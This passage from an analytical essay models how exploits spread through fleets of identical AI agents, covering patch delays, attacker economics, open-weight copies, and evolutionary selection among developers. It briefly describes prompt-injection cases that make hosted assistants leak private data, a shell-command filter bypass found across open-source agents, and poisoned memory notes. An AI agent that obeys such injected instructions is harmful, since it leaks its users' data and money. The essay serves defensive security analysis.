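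These figures may not apply to every fleet. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have raised the transfer rates. But they compared models from different companies, and ten variants that one developer made from a single model would probably share more flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) predicts that an evasion that works on one instance will work on its siblings. A money pump might transfer less well than a prompt injection, because it depends on a model's particular preferences rather than its general readiness to follow instructions.

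#### When division slows the patches

Ten variants also need more maintenance, which Reid and colleagues count against variety. If each variant belongs to a separate developer with a smaller staff, patches may take longer. Ten variants deter the attacker only if each developer patches within ten days. If T grows as fast as k, dividing the agents into more variants adds no deterrence.

A patch for one variant also protects only a tenth of the copies. It saves the owners $18.1 million, so if it still costs $2 million, it pays the developer only if s is above about 11%, compared with 1.1% for the undivided fleet. If s is 5%, the developer of an undivided fleet will patch after three days, but nobody will patch the variants. An exploit against one variant can then run all year and collect $18.25 million, compared with $1.5 million from the whole undivided fleet. Dividing the fleet therefore makes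 these owners worse off unless someone else pays for the patches or one patch can easily be adapted for all ten variants.

### What happens when exploits get cheaper

The $500,000 figure for an exploit could be much too low or much too high. According to Pesoli and colleagues, a broker offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way to break into an iPhone through an unknown flaw. By contrast, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred automated attempts to exploit the Firefox browser and got two crude exploits, both in a test version with some security features removed.

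Exploits against AI agents may be cheaper still. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition with a $40,000 prize pool that produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prize money per attack. This understates the cost, since many participants worked for little or nothing and the organizers showed them the conversation they were attacking. Many of the attacks also failed when the organizers reran them on the same model. But if a reliable exploit cost even $5,000, the delay that deters an attack on a million copies would fall from one day to about 14 minutes.

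AI is reducing these costs. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured this on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They ran GPT-5 on simulated copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It found two exploitable contracts worth $3,694 in total, and the run cost $3,476, so the average profit was $109 per exploit. Attackers could therefore make a small profit without knowing in advance which contracts were flawed. Across four successive Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. All of these models date from 2025, and attackers can now use much stronger ones.

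If C_e fell by 70.2% in our illustration, it would be $149,000, and attacking each of the ten variants would yield a profit of $1,000. The deterrent effect of variety and speed falls in proportion to C_e, so the developer would need more than three times as many variants, or patches more than three times as fast, to regain the same protection.

AI can also increase how much an attacker earns from a flaw. On one contract in Xiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated money, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by looking for other places with the same flaw and emptying those too. In their data, the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held and hardly at all on how complex the exploit was. This suggests that, for a fleet of agents, the number of copies and the money they control predict the risk better than the complexity of possible attacks.

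Developers can use the same tools to find flaws first, but finding flaws is only part of the cost of a patch. Pesoli and colleagues add up the costs of generating reports, confirming them, showing that a flaw matters, preparing a repair, and reviewing and releasing it. AI has reduced the cost of generating reports the most. When Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox, it sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's developer, which accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities. Mozilla had to check about five reports for each real vulnerability, so C_p may fall more slowly than C_e.

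### When both sides get faster

The patch delay in the payoff model is the time the developer takes to notice an exploit plus the time it then takes to prepare the repair. Exploiting only a few copies a day to delay detection doesn't help the attacker if each exploited copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of setting off an alarm, because the attacker then collects about $500 on average before the first alarm, however slow the theft. Nearly all the income has to come between the alarm and the patch, so the attacker does best by exploiting every copy at once. If only large total losses set off the alarm, however, a slow theft can continue for much longer.

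*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the two parts separately and lets the number of attackers grow in the meantime. It uses a branching process, a model of a population in which each member can bring in others at random. Here the members are attackers working on the same flaw. Each one attracts new attackers at a rate λ, while others arrive on their own at a rate λ₀. Each attacker carries out an exploit and then leaves, at a rate θ, so the attack grows at the rate κ = λ − θ.

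The developer discovers a flaw at a rate δ, which takes 1/δ units of time on average. Discovered flaws wait in a queue for a repair team that can fix μ flaws per unit of time, while γ new ones appear. Waiting and repair together take 1/ρ on average, where ρ = μ − γ is the team's spare capacity. The expected number of exploits before a flaw is patched is

(θλ₀/κ) × [(G − 1)/κ − 1/ρ − 1/δ], where G = δρ / ((δ − κ)(ρ − κ))

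This holds only if the attack's growth rate, κ, is lower than both defensive rates, δ and ρ. As κ approaches either of them, G and the expected number of exploits grow without limit.

In Cosandal and colleagues' baseline case, γ is 0.8, μ is 1, δ and θ are both 0.25, and λ and λ₀ are both 0.4. Their formula gives an expected 34 exploits per flaw. If AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, which they model by doubling λ, λ₀, δ and μ, the expected number becomes unbounded. The table shows these two cases, followed by two more that we can calculate from the same formula.

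| Case | Attack growth (κ) | Discovery rate (δ) | Spare repair capacity (ρ) | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides doubled | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| Both doubled, with the defense rebalanced | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| Both doubled, and attackers leave twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |

Repair is the bottleneck in the baseline, because the team spends four-fifths of its capacity keeping up with new flaws. Doubling the team's speed raises its spare capacity sixfold, from 0.20 to 1.20, since new flaws don't appear any faster. The discovery rate only doubles, from 0.25 to 0.50, so discovery becomes the bottleneck. Attackers attract others twice as fast but don't leave any sooner, so attack growth rises from 0.15 to 0.55 and now exceeds the discovery rate.

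After the doubling, the average flaw lasts 2.8 units of time instead of 9. But the chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after time t shrinks like e^(−0.50t), while the number of attackers grows like e^(0.55t). Their product keeps growing, so the rare flaws that stay hidden longest account for most of the exploits. This is a more extreme form of the problem of the occasional 30-day patch. A developer who reports only an average patch delay could show a large improvement while expected losses rise sharply.

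A real fleet's losses are bounded because there are only N copies to exploit, and in the payoff model the total can't exceed N·g·H. For a fleet, the result means some flaws will probably last until attackers have reached nearly every copy. Attackers may also lose interest, and in Cosandal and colleagues' second model, where a flaw's attraction fades with time, the expected number stays finite.

The jump from 34 to unbounded also depends on which rates AI leaves unchanged. If every rate doubled, including the rates at which attackers leave and new flaws appear, the same contest would run twice as fast and the number would still be 34. If attackers leave twice as fast but new flaws appear no faster, the number falls to 6.6. It is hard to say which of these is closest to reality, but a trader with a working money pump has no reason to leave after one use. If attackers never left, the attack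 would outgrow both defensive rates even in the baseline.

Growth can be fast. Cosandal and colleagues cite a reported campaign in 2026 in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut's software. The agents took under four hours to break into their first real system, and the campaign reached at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

Cosandal and colleagues prove that if a developer can shift effort between discovery and repair at a constant rate, the best division makes δ and ρ equal. After the doubling, this would mean moving effort from repair to discovery until both rates are 0.85. The expected number would then be about 3.8 instead of unbounded, for the same total effort. The developer in the original example fell behind because it put too much of the improvement into repair, which was no longer slow.

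Pesoli and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move the other way, from discovery to checking and repair. The two papers differ partly because every report in Cosandal and colleagues' queue concerns a real flaw. Suppose that after the doubling, each real flaw came with one false report that took just as long to handle. The team would receive 1.6 reports per unit of time instead of 0.8, and its spare capacity would fall from 1.20 to 0.40, below the attack's growth rate of 0.55. More searching would then make things worse unless the developer could quickly discard the false reports.

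## Checking how fast and how far a fix reaches the copies

The payoff model gave the whole fleet a single patch delay, T. A real fleet usually has several, because customers run their copies in different places and on different terms. To find the delays, list every place where copies run. For each place, note who can change the copies and how long a change takes, counting from the first use of the exploit. If the first group has N₁ copies and a delay of T₁ days, the second N₂ copies and a delay of T₂ days, and so on, the owners lose

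total loss = g × (N₁·T₁ + N₂·T₂ + …)

where g is still the daily loss per copy.

The list should also separate the parts of an agent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, runs on the user's machine but typically sends its requests to a language model on a company's servers. That company can change the model for everyone overnight, while the program around the model changes only when the user updates it.

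### Copies on the developer's servers

In 2026 two security companies separately found ways to make Rovo, a hosted assistant that searches a business's documents and task lists, send private data to an outsider. One, Varonis, found that a link could carry an attacker's instructions into the chat. Rovo's developer, Atlassian, fixed this on its own servers on July 8, according to The Hacker News (2026), and customers had nothing to install.

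The other company, PromptArmor, hid its instructions in a document that a user might ask Rovo to work on. It told Atlassian about the attack on May 23, and said the attack still worked when it published its findings 74 days later, on August 5. The Hacker News could not confirm what Atlassian did after that. Instructions hidden in a document may be harder to block than a link. Neither security company reported an attack on a real organization.

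So central control helps a fix reach the copies, but the fix can still be slow. A million hosted fruit buyers would lose $37 million if a patch took 74 days, compared with $1.5 million if it took three. Their owners could do little about it. For example, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian's customers can limit which apps and groups use Rovo but cannot remove it completely.

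### Customers who keep an older version

Businesses that build agents on another company's model often request a particular version by name, because an update could change how their agent behaves. The developer still runs these copies and can put a filter in front of the old version at any time. But retraining produces a new version, which reaches the customer only when the customer switches to it or the developer retires the old one.

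In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, the company announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model went offline on November 30. Without such an announcement, an old version can stay in use much longer. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will be available until at least November 9, 2027. Amazon Bedrock and part of Google's cloud service also offer Claude models and set their own retirement dates, so a version may remain available on one platform after it has been retired on another.

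OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' for specialized variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It can move faster if safety or compliance requires it. For GPT-4o, the listed notice date of October 14, 2026 is only three months before the shutdown date of January 14, 2027. The model left the ChatGPT menu in February 2026, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), so business customers have it for about eleven months longer than ChatGPT users.

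Google sometimes switches customers to a newer model itself. On October 8, 2026, it announced that it was automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud also offers aliases, names that always point to the latest stable version. But Google still serves the much older Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, so you need to know the exact version name an agent uses and the rule that applies to it, not just which company's model it is.

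Suppose half of the million fruit buyers use the current version and get a retrained model on day three. The other half belong to customers who keep the old version until the developer retires it. If the developer gives 60 days' notice of the retirement when it releases the new model, those copies stay exposed for 63 days and the total loss is $16.5 million. With six months' notice, it is about $47 million. A filter that covered both versions on day three would keep the loss at $1.5 million, so these customers' losses depend heavily on whether the developer can stop the exploit without retraining.

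### Copies that users update themselves

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modeled what happens when the users of ordinary software have to install patches. Their model has three delays:

- **Writing the patch.** For 78% of flaws, a patch exists before the flaw becomes public. For the rest, their fitted curve has half the patches appearing within about ten days, though some take months.
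- **Installing it.** About half of machines have a patch within 100 days. This is a half-life curve like Geer's, with an average wait of 144 days, so the share still unpatched after t days is e^(−t/144).
- **Writing an exploit.** The probability that an exploit exists after t days is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t).

The share of machines that attackers can exploit is then

share exploitable = share still unpatched × probability that an exploit exists

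For flaws that become public before a patch exists, this share peaks at 41% after 55 days, when about 78% of machines lack the patch and the chance that an exploit exists is about 52%. After a year, the share is still 8.5%.

Lohn and Jackson concluded that AI would help defenders more by speeding up installation than by writing patches. From the same formulas, we can calculate that if developers wrote every patch instantly, the peak would fall only from 41% to 36%. If developers wrote patches no faster but users installed them five times as fast, the peak would fall to about 28%, and less than 1% of machines would be exploitable after a year.

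In the fruit buyer's case, the developer still writes the patch in three days, but now each restaurant has to install it, with an average wait of 144 days. The average copy is exposed for 147 days, so the million copies lose

1,000,000 × $0.50 × 147 = $73.5 million

instead of $1.5 million. Writing the patch instantly would save only $1.5 million of this. Smaller fleets also become worth attacking. At a cost of $500,000, the exploit paid only against more than about 333,000 copies when the developer could patch them all in three days. Now it pays against about 6,800.

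#### How the delays have changed

The time attackers need has shrunk since 2022. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that, by Google's figures, the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, which means attacks began on average a week before the patch was released. These averages leave out flaws that nobody exploits. But for a flaw with an exploit from the first day, Lohn and Jackson's exploitable share after 55 days would be 78% instead of 41%.

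Installation now seems to start faster than in Lohn and Jackson's model but to leave more machines unpatched in the long run. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion Qualys repair records for flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known targets of attackers. In 2025, 35% of the affected instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. With Lohn and Jackson's average wait of 144 days, 82% would still have been open. But their average doesn't capture the roughly 9% of instances that showed no sign of being repaired.

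If 9% of the restaurants never install the patch and the others install it fast enough to match the 28-day figure, the million copies lose about $28 million in the first year. That is well below the $68 million that the 144-day average gives, but $16 million of the $28 million comes from the 9%. Reminding the typical restaurant to update a few days sooner would save much less than finding the restaurants that never update.

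According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi blames the volume of work. Organizations closed more flaws than ever, but the number of affected instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

#### Self-installed AI software

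Those figures come mostly from organizations with staff to install patches. Individuals who run AI software may do worse. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet addresses running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. For each of five security fixes, 0.43% to 2.90% of the outdated addresses later ran a fixed version, while 30% to 65% disappeared. Some of the missing machines may have upgraded and changed address, so the true rate is probably higher. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses also appeared with software older than the fix, much as new machines kept appearing with the Code Red flaw two decades earlier.

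*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, for OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. That is about six a day, whereas Microsoft released essential patches about once every six days in 2003. One update can fix many flaws, so users don't have to update OpenClaw six times a day, but a user who skips a month misses many fixes. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* found tens of thousands of copies open to the internet and flagged 35.4% of them as vulnerable. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that by late March more than 500,000 copies were open to the internet, and that attackers could take over at least 15,000 of them by known methods.

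A patch to one product also leaves the same flaw unfixed in others. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI examined 11 open-source agents and found the same kind of flaw in 10 of them. These agents check the text of a command before running it, but the computer may interpret that text differently from the filter, so a harmful command can get through. Only one agent, Continue, blocked every attempt. The agents listed in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) are separate projects, so ten teams each have to write a fix and get their own users to install it. The ten shared a way of building filters, which counting shared models or vendors would not have revealed.

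### Open-weight models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. Download counts don't reliably show how many copies exist, because one machine may download the model repeatedly and one download can supply thousands of copies.

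The developer can publish a better version, but it protects only the people who adopt it. The developer can also supply filters with the model, but anyone who has the model can easily switch them off. Many users also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a model may lose some of its original alignment this way. A new release doesn't include the user's changes, so a user who wants to keep them has a good reason to put off the update, because they would have to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result again.

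A company other than the developer can still patch copies of an open-weight model centrally. If it runs an open-weight fruit-buying agent on its own servers for a thousand restaurants, it can repair all thousand copies at once. The list should therefore record who runs the copies, even when someone else trained the model.

### Adding up the groups

The next table applies the procedure to an invented mix of a million fruit-buying agents. The developer has a retrained model ready on day three. Customers on the older version keep using it through a 60-day notice period, other users install the patch after 144 days on average, and the people running the open-weight copies don't fix them within the year.

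| Where the copies run | Who can change them | Copies | Patch delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, current version | The developer | 600,000 | 3 days | $0.9 million |
| Developer's servers, older version | The developer by filter, the customer by switching | 250,000 | 63 days | $7.9 million |
| Users' own machines | Each user | 100,000 | 147 days on average | $7.4 million |
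| Open-weight copies run by others | Whoever runs the copy | 50,000 | 365 days | $9.1 million |

The total is about $25 million. The 600,000 copies that the developer can repair directly account for less than 4% of it, and the 50,000 open-weight copies for more than a third. An attacker can keep using an exploit for a year, even though it lasts only three days in the largest group.

Preparing the patch twice as fast would save only about $0.7 million, while adding a filter to the older version on day three would save $7.5 million. Speed matters most when the developer runs nearly all the copies and can change them together.

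An installed agent that updates itself may belong closer to the first row than the third. For such an agent, asking what share of copies run the fixed version after a week and after a month is better than relying on the words "automatic updates."

### When the copies are no longer alike

The calculations so far treat a copy as safe once it has the patch. That may not hold, because developers usually test a patch on a standard copy and customers change theirs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how agents such as OpenClaw can also change themselves, by installing add-ons called skills or editing their own code.

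Suppose the fruit buyer's new filter records purchases and blocks any swap that would complete a circle. It works on the standard copy, but one restaurant has added a tool that lets its copy order by email. The filter doesn't record those purchases, so the trader can keep exploiting that copy by email.

Updates can cause similar mismatches. When Google replaced its Antigravity agent in September 2026, customers who used Google's remote environment and read only the agent's final output had to change nothing but the agent's name. For customers who ran the tools on their own machines, the file-writing tool had a new name and a separate tool handled edits. A customer's safety filter that looked for the old name would have missed both tools.

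Checking the added tools one by one doesn't solve this. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that the scanners for OpenClaw skills assess each skill separately, not the agent that uses it. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) also found that scanners caught only between about 22% and 61% of the problem skills in OpenClaw's public registry.

Instructions and settings also matter. If the developer patches the fruit buyer with a new instruction never to trade in circles, a copy whose owner has told it to accept every swap from a trusted supplier has conflicting instructions and may follow the owner's. A setting can also make the same flaw more dangerous. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant that let other browser extensions trigger some of its built-in tasks. The security company that found the flaw rated its severity high by default, but critical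 for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

A problem can persist in a copy's memory after the model is retrained. For example, a copy may have saved a note, perhaps at the trader's suggestion, that quinces are always worth a small fee. The retrained model will still read the note and may pay the fee again. To remove the problem completely, the developer would have to find and delete such notes in each copy's memory, but it may not have permission to read those memories.

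A sensible check after the patch is to run a harmless version of the exploit against a random sample of customized copies. If 1% of copies have a customization that defeats the patch, the developer needs to sample 299 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Testing only the standard copy would never reveal the problem, because it lacks the customization. In a fleet of a million, that 1% is 10,000 copies, which together would keep losing $5,000 a day while the developer's records listed them as repaired.

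## Finding what selection acts on when all copies are the same

Suppose traders exploit fruit-buying agents for a year, and the agents in use at the end are more coherent than those at the start. Selection would explain this if restaurants had dropped the agents that traders could cheat and kept the others. But the developers may have retrained their agents instead, in which case average coherence rose without one agent displacing another.

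### Three conditions for selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ in form or behavior.
2. **Differences in success.** Some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
3. **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents in how well they do.

Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection. It doesn't mention genes. Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work just as well, and that populations or species can take the place of individuals. Selection doesn't require death or scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. We can therefore apply the conditions to copies,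 versions and developers.

Identical copies fail the first condition. A restaurant that loses money may shut its copy down, while a restaurant that no trader approached keeps its copy running. But the surviving copies have the same circular preferences as those that were shut down, so no selection has occurred. *Grades of Organization and the Units of Selection Controversy* (2022) states that selection requires different alternatives.

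Copies also poorly meet the requirement of inheritance. When a restaurant orders another copy, the developer makes it from the current version, not from the existing copy that has done best. Customized copies do vary, but this matters for selection only if someone reproduces the customization, as when an owner opens a second restaurant and reuses the settings from the first.

Versions can meet all three conditions. Two releases may rank fruit differently, a new release usually keeps much of the one before it, and one release can end up with more copies than another. However, a version's success may have little to do with its preferences. A developer may retire even a coherent version because a cheaper model is ready.

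Developers differ in their agents and in their update processes. They also grow at different rates, and each keeps most of its staff and habits from one year to the next. Growing while staying much the same takes the place of reproduction, since companies don't have offspring. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) maintain that only variation, selection and inheritance can explain how such populations evolve, in human society as well as in nature.

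Selection at one level can work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a mold in which abnormal particles crowd out the normal ones inside the cells, but a mold with only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, a version of the fruit buyer that accepts offers quickly might please users and so come to make up most of its developer's copies, while the developer loses customers to a rival because traders can easily cheat it.

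### Measuring selection with the Price equation

The biologist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

With developers as the units, the symbols mean the following:

- z is the trait, in this case a coherence score from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no circular preferences.
- w is a developer's growth, the number of copies it has at the end of the period divided by the number at the start. In biology this is fitness.
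- w̄ is the average of w.
- Δz is the change in a developer's own score during the period.
- E means the average, with each developer counted in proportion to its copies at the start.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which equals E(w·z) − w̄·E(z). It is positive if developers with higher scores tend to grow faster.

The first term measures selection. The second measures how much the agents changed between the start and the end, giving more weight to developers that grew more. This second term includes the effects of mutation in biology, but in a fleet it mainly reflects the developer's updates.

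Price also produced a version for groups within a population, which Lehtonen describes in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*. It splits the covariance in two:

Cov(w, z) = covariance between developers + average covariance within developers

The first part compares the developers' averages. The second part compares the copies inside each fleet, and it is zero when the copies are identical, even if some do much better than others. If half of a developer's customers abandoned their copies and the other half doubled theirs, w would vary a great deal within the fleet, but z would still be the same for every copy.

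#### An illustration with two developers

These numbers are invented. Developers A and B each have 500,000 copies. A's agents have a coherence score of 0.6 and B's have a score of 0.8, so the average is 0.7. Traders exploit A's agents more, and some restaurants switch from A to B, which leaves A with 45% of the market and B with 55%. A's growth is then 0.9, B's is 1.1, and the average is 1. The selection term is

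(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.8) − 0.7 = 0.01

Then A retrains its agents and their score rises to 0.7. The second term is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045

The average rises from 0.7 to 0.755, and 82% of the increase comes from A's deliberate update. If A had instead added a filter that blocked the trades but left the preferences alone, the second term would have been zero and the average would have risen only to 0.71, though the restaurants might not have noticed any difference.

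The within-developer part isn't always zero, because a developer may have more than one version in use. Suppose half of A's copies ran an old version with a score of 0.5 and half ran a new one with a score of 0.7. If all the restaurants that left A had been using the old version, selection within A's fleet would add another 0.005 to the average. Central patching tends to remove this kind of selection by moving every copy to the same version.

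The equation holds whatever caused the changes. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, call it a statistical identity and argue that we can read its terms as causes only if we add assumptions about what causes what. If B had won its extra customers by cutting prices, the first term would still be 0.01, even though exploitation played no part. To attribute that term to the traders, we would need to know why the restaurants switched.

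### Does competition make developers efficient?

Economists have argued since 1950 about whether competition between companies works like natural selection. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that companies can't foresee the results of their decisions and so can't maximize profits in any useful sense. He argued that the market still selects among them, because only companies that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

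Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so before long the only people still driving are on that road. An economist who knew where the gas was could have predicted this, although none of the travelers planned it.

Alchian made the modest claim that a company only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business prospers when its behavior happens to match informed profit maximization and otherwise tends to lose resources (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, 2002). Economists could therefore treat companies as if they maximized profits, even if managers decided by habit or chance.

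The argument from money pumps to coherent agents has much the same form, so the objections to Friedman are worth considering here too.

Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument in his dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He reports in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that whether his models of an evolving industry supported Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. After the dissertation, Winter and Richard Nelson raised another problem, which Blume and Easley also quote: the most profitable way of making decisions may change with market conditions. For example, a developer that tests every patch for three weeks may do best while exploits are rare, and one that releases patches within hours may do best when exploits are common, so neither would win permanently if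 conditions kept changing.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that if we believe in profit maximization only because selection penalizes departures from it, we should assume the selection and work out what follows, instead of assuming the maximization. Likewise, if we expect agents to be coherent because of exploitation, we have to examine how exploitation affects them. In a fleet, it affects them through the developer.

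Blume and Easley worked out when Friedman's conclusion holds. In their first model, owners can invest only in their own companies and only out of past earnings. Companies that maximize profits then drive out less profitable ones, provided that their rate of return is consistently higher and all the owners are equally patient. If some owners are more patient than others, a patient owner who reinvests more can outlast an impatient owner with a more profitable company.

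Blume and Easley's second model adds outside investors, and its result is much weaker. Selection now acts on the investors' ways of choosing companies, and companies grow or shrink with their investors' wealth. Investors with mistaken beliefs don't necessarily lose their money, and in some examples they grow richer and keep inefficient companies going indefinitely. An AI developer that relies more on investors than on sales could therefore lose customers to exploits for years and still expand, if its investors cared more about the capabilities of its next AI model.

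### The update process as an inherited trait

If selection acts on developers, it must act on a trait that lasts. A developer's current model is a poor candidate because the developer will replace it, perhaps within months. The way the developer finds and repairs faults probably changes more slowly.

*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Winter and Nelson, 1982) builds its theory of companies around traits like this, called routines. Collins, in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, describes routines as the theory's equivalent of genes. Companies search for better routines or imitate those of others, and successful companies grow at the expense of the rest. Collins adds that this isn't necessarily natural selection in the strict Darwinian sense, because "evolutionary" refers to the theory's focus on dynamic change.

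Winter's evidence for routines comes partly from researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who observed large companies directly and found that the companies followed standard operating procedures instead of calculating the best price or output case by case. A developer is also unlikely to compare N·g·(H − T) with C_p for every exploit. It may instead have a rule, such as repairing within a week anything that costs customers more than $100,000. By Friedman's argument, a developer whose rule usually gave the right answer would do about as well as one that did the calculation.

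Winter distinguishes the written procedure from what people repeatedly do. Only what people do affects losses, so selection can act only on that. A developer may promise in its security policy to answer every report within three days but take three weeks. To describe a developer's update process, you would look at the dates of past reports and repairs before reading the policy.

Routines also spread between companies. For Alchian, the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection are imitation, innovation and positive profits. A developer's update process can spread because rivals copy it, even if none of them go out of business. However, outsiders see only parts of that process. If developer B's agents suffer fewer losses, rivals might copy the monthly security notices that B publishes, when the losses are actually lower because of an internal alarm that B has never mentioned.

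### Are a few developers enough?

Selection can work through differences in developers' growth, even if none go bankrupt. But it also needs plenty of variety, and the market for AI models has little, because almost all prominent agents run on models from three companies.

In Alchian's example, travelers choose at random among ten roads, only one of which has gas. Among a thousand travelers, some will almost certainly take that road, but with three, the chance that any of them does is only 27%. Likewise, if good update processes are rare, three developers may not have one among them, and selection can't favor a process that nobody has tried.

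With so few companies, it is also hard to distinguish selection from luck. Suppose the developers rank in the same order for growth as for the quality of their update processes. With three developers, this would happen by chance one time in six, and with ten, about one time in 3.6 million.

Survival is poor evidence as well. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, with no skill involved. Alchian argues that we can't infer anything from a company's long life until we know how many others started.

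Other research suggests that selection among companies can even favor the wrong ones. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, reviews several ways this can happen:

- In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, performance depends on skill and on luck. If the luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme, the best performers after a while are mostly lucky, and selection can work against the most skilled.
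- Barnett argues that large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, so they can survive even when they compete poorly.
- A harmful trait can spread alongside a useful one. Customers who choose a developer for its capable model get its update process too, even if that process is bad.

The last of these seems the most serious for AI agents. A restaurant chooses an agent for its price, its abilities and its fit with the restaurant's other software. Unless exploits cause large and visible losses, a developer's update process probably has little effect on which developers grow.

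A crisis may distort selection further. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (Klein, 2007) discusses a study of Japanese companies in the 1990s by Nishimura and colleagues, who found that relatively efficient companies closed during the banking crisis of 1996–97 while relatively inefficient ones survived. They concluded that natural selection had malfunctioned. Klein presents a rival explanation, in which selection still worked but unusual behavior by the banks made it favor the most and the least efficient companies over those in between. On either account, a company's survival depended on who supplied its money as well as on how well it was run.

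#### How fast the market would work

Even if exploitation reliably moved customers from A to B, the shift would be slow. In the illustration, B gains on A by a factor of 55/45, or 1.22, each period. At that rate, A's fleet would take 11.5 periods to shrink to a tenth of the size of B's. Lewontin gives an example of much stronger selection in evening primroses, where one type of pollen outcompetes another by 2.7 to 1 and cuts the weaker type's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. If a market period is a quarter of a year, A's fleet would take almost three years to shrink that far, whereas A could retrain its model within weeks.

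Selection might also stop early. If A patches within three days, the $500,000 exploit from the earlier example is profitable only while A has more than about 333,000 copies. With the total market fixed at a million copies, A's fleet would fall below that number in the fourth period. The traders would then give up and A's customers would have no further reason to leave, so nearly a third of the agents on the market could keep their circular preferences. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. Lewontin thought it might even be the usual kind of selection in nature.

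So competition between developers probably puts some pressure on their update processes. But with three main suppliers, that pressure is slow, easily outweighed by other differences, and a poor basis for predicting that agents will become coherent.

### Selection before release

Selection still acts on the agents' own traits, but it does so before release. Developers usually train several candidate versions, test them and choose one. The candidates differ, and the chosen one may be copied a million times while the rest are never released. On this view the developer only transmits the pressure. When traders exploit incoherent agents, the developer loses money and then chooses more coherent candidates.

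The Price equation supports part of this reply. Suppose A has five candidates, with coherence scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and releases the last. The candidates' average score is 0.60, and the covariance between score and success is 0.10. This covariance equals the entire improvement from 0.60 to 0.70, which appeared in the second term when the developers were the units. The same event therefore counts as a deliberate update if we compare developers, and as selection if we compare candidates. Although 82% of the change happened inside A, that doesn't show that A acted independently of the traders.

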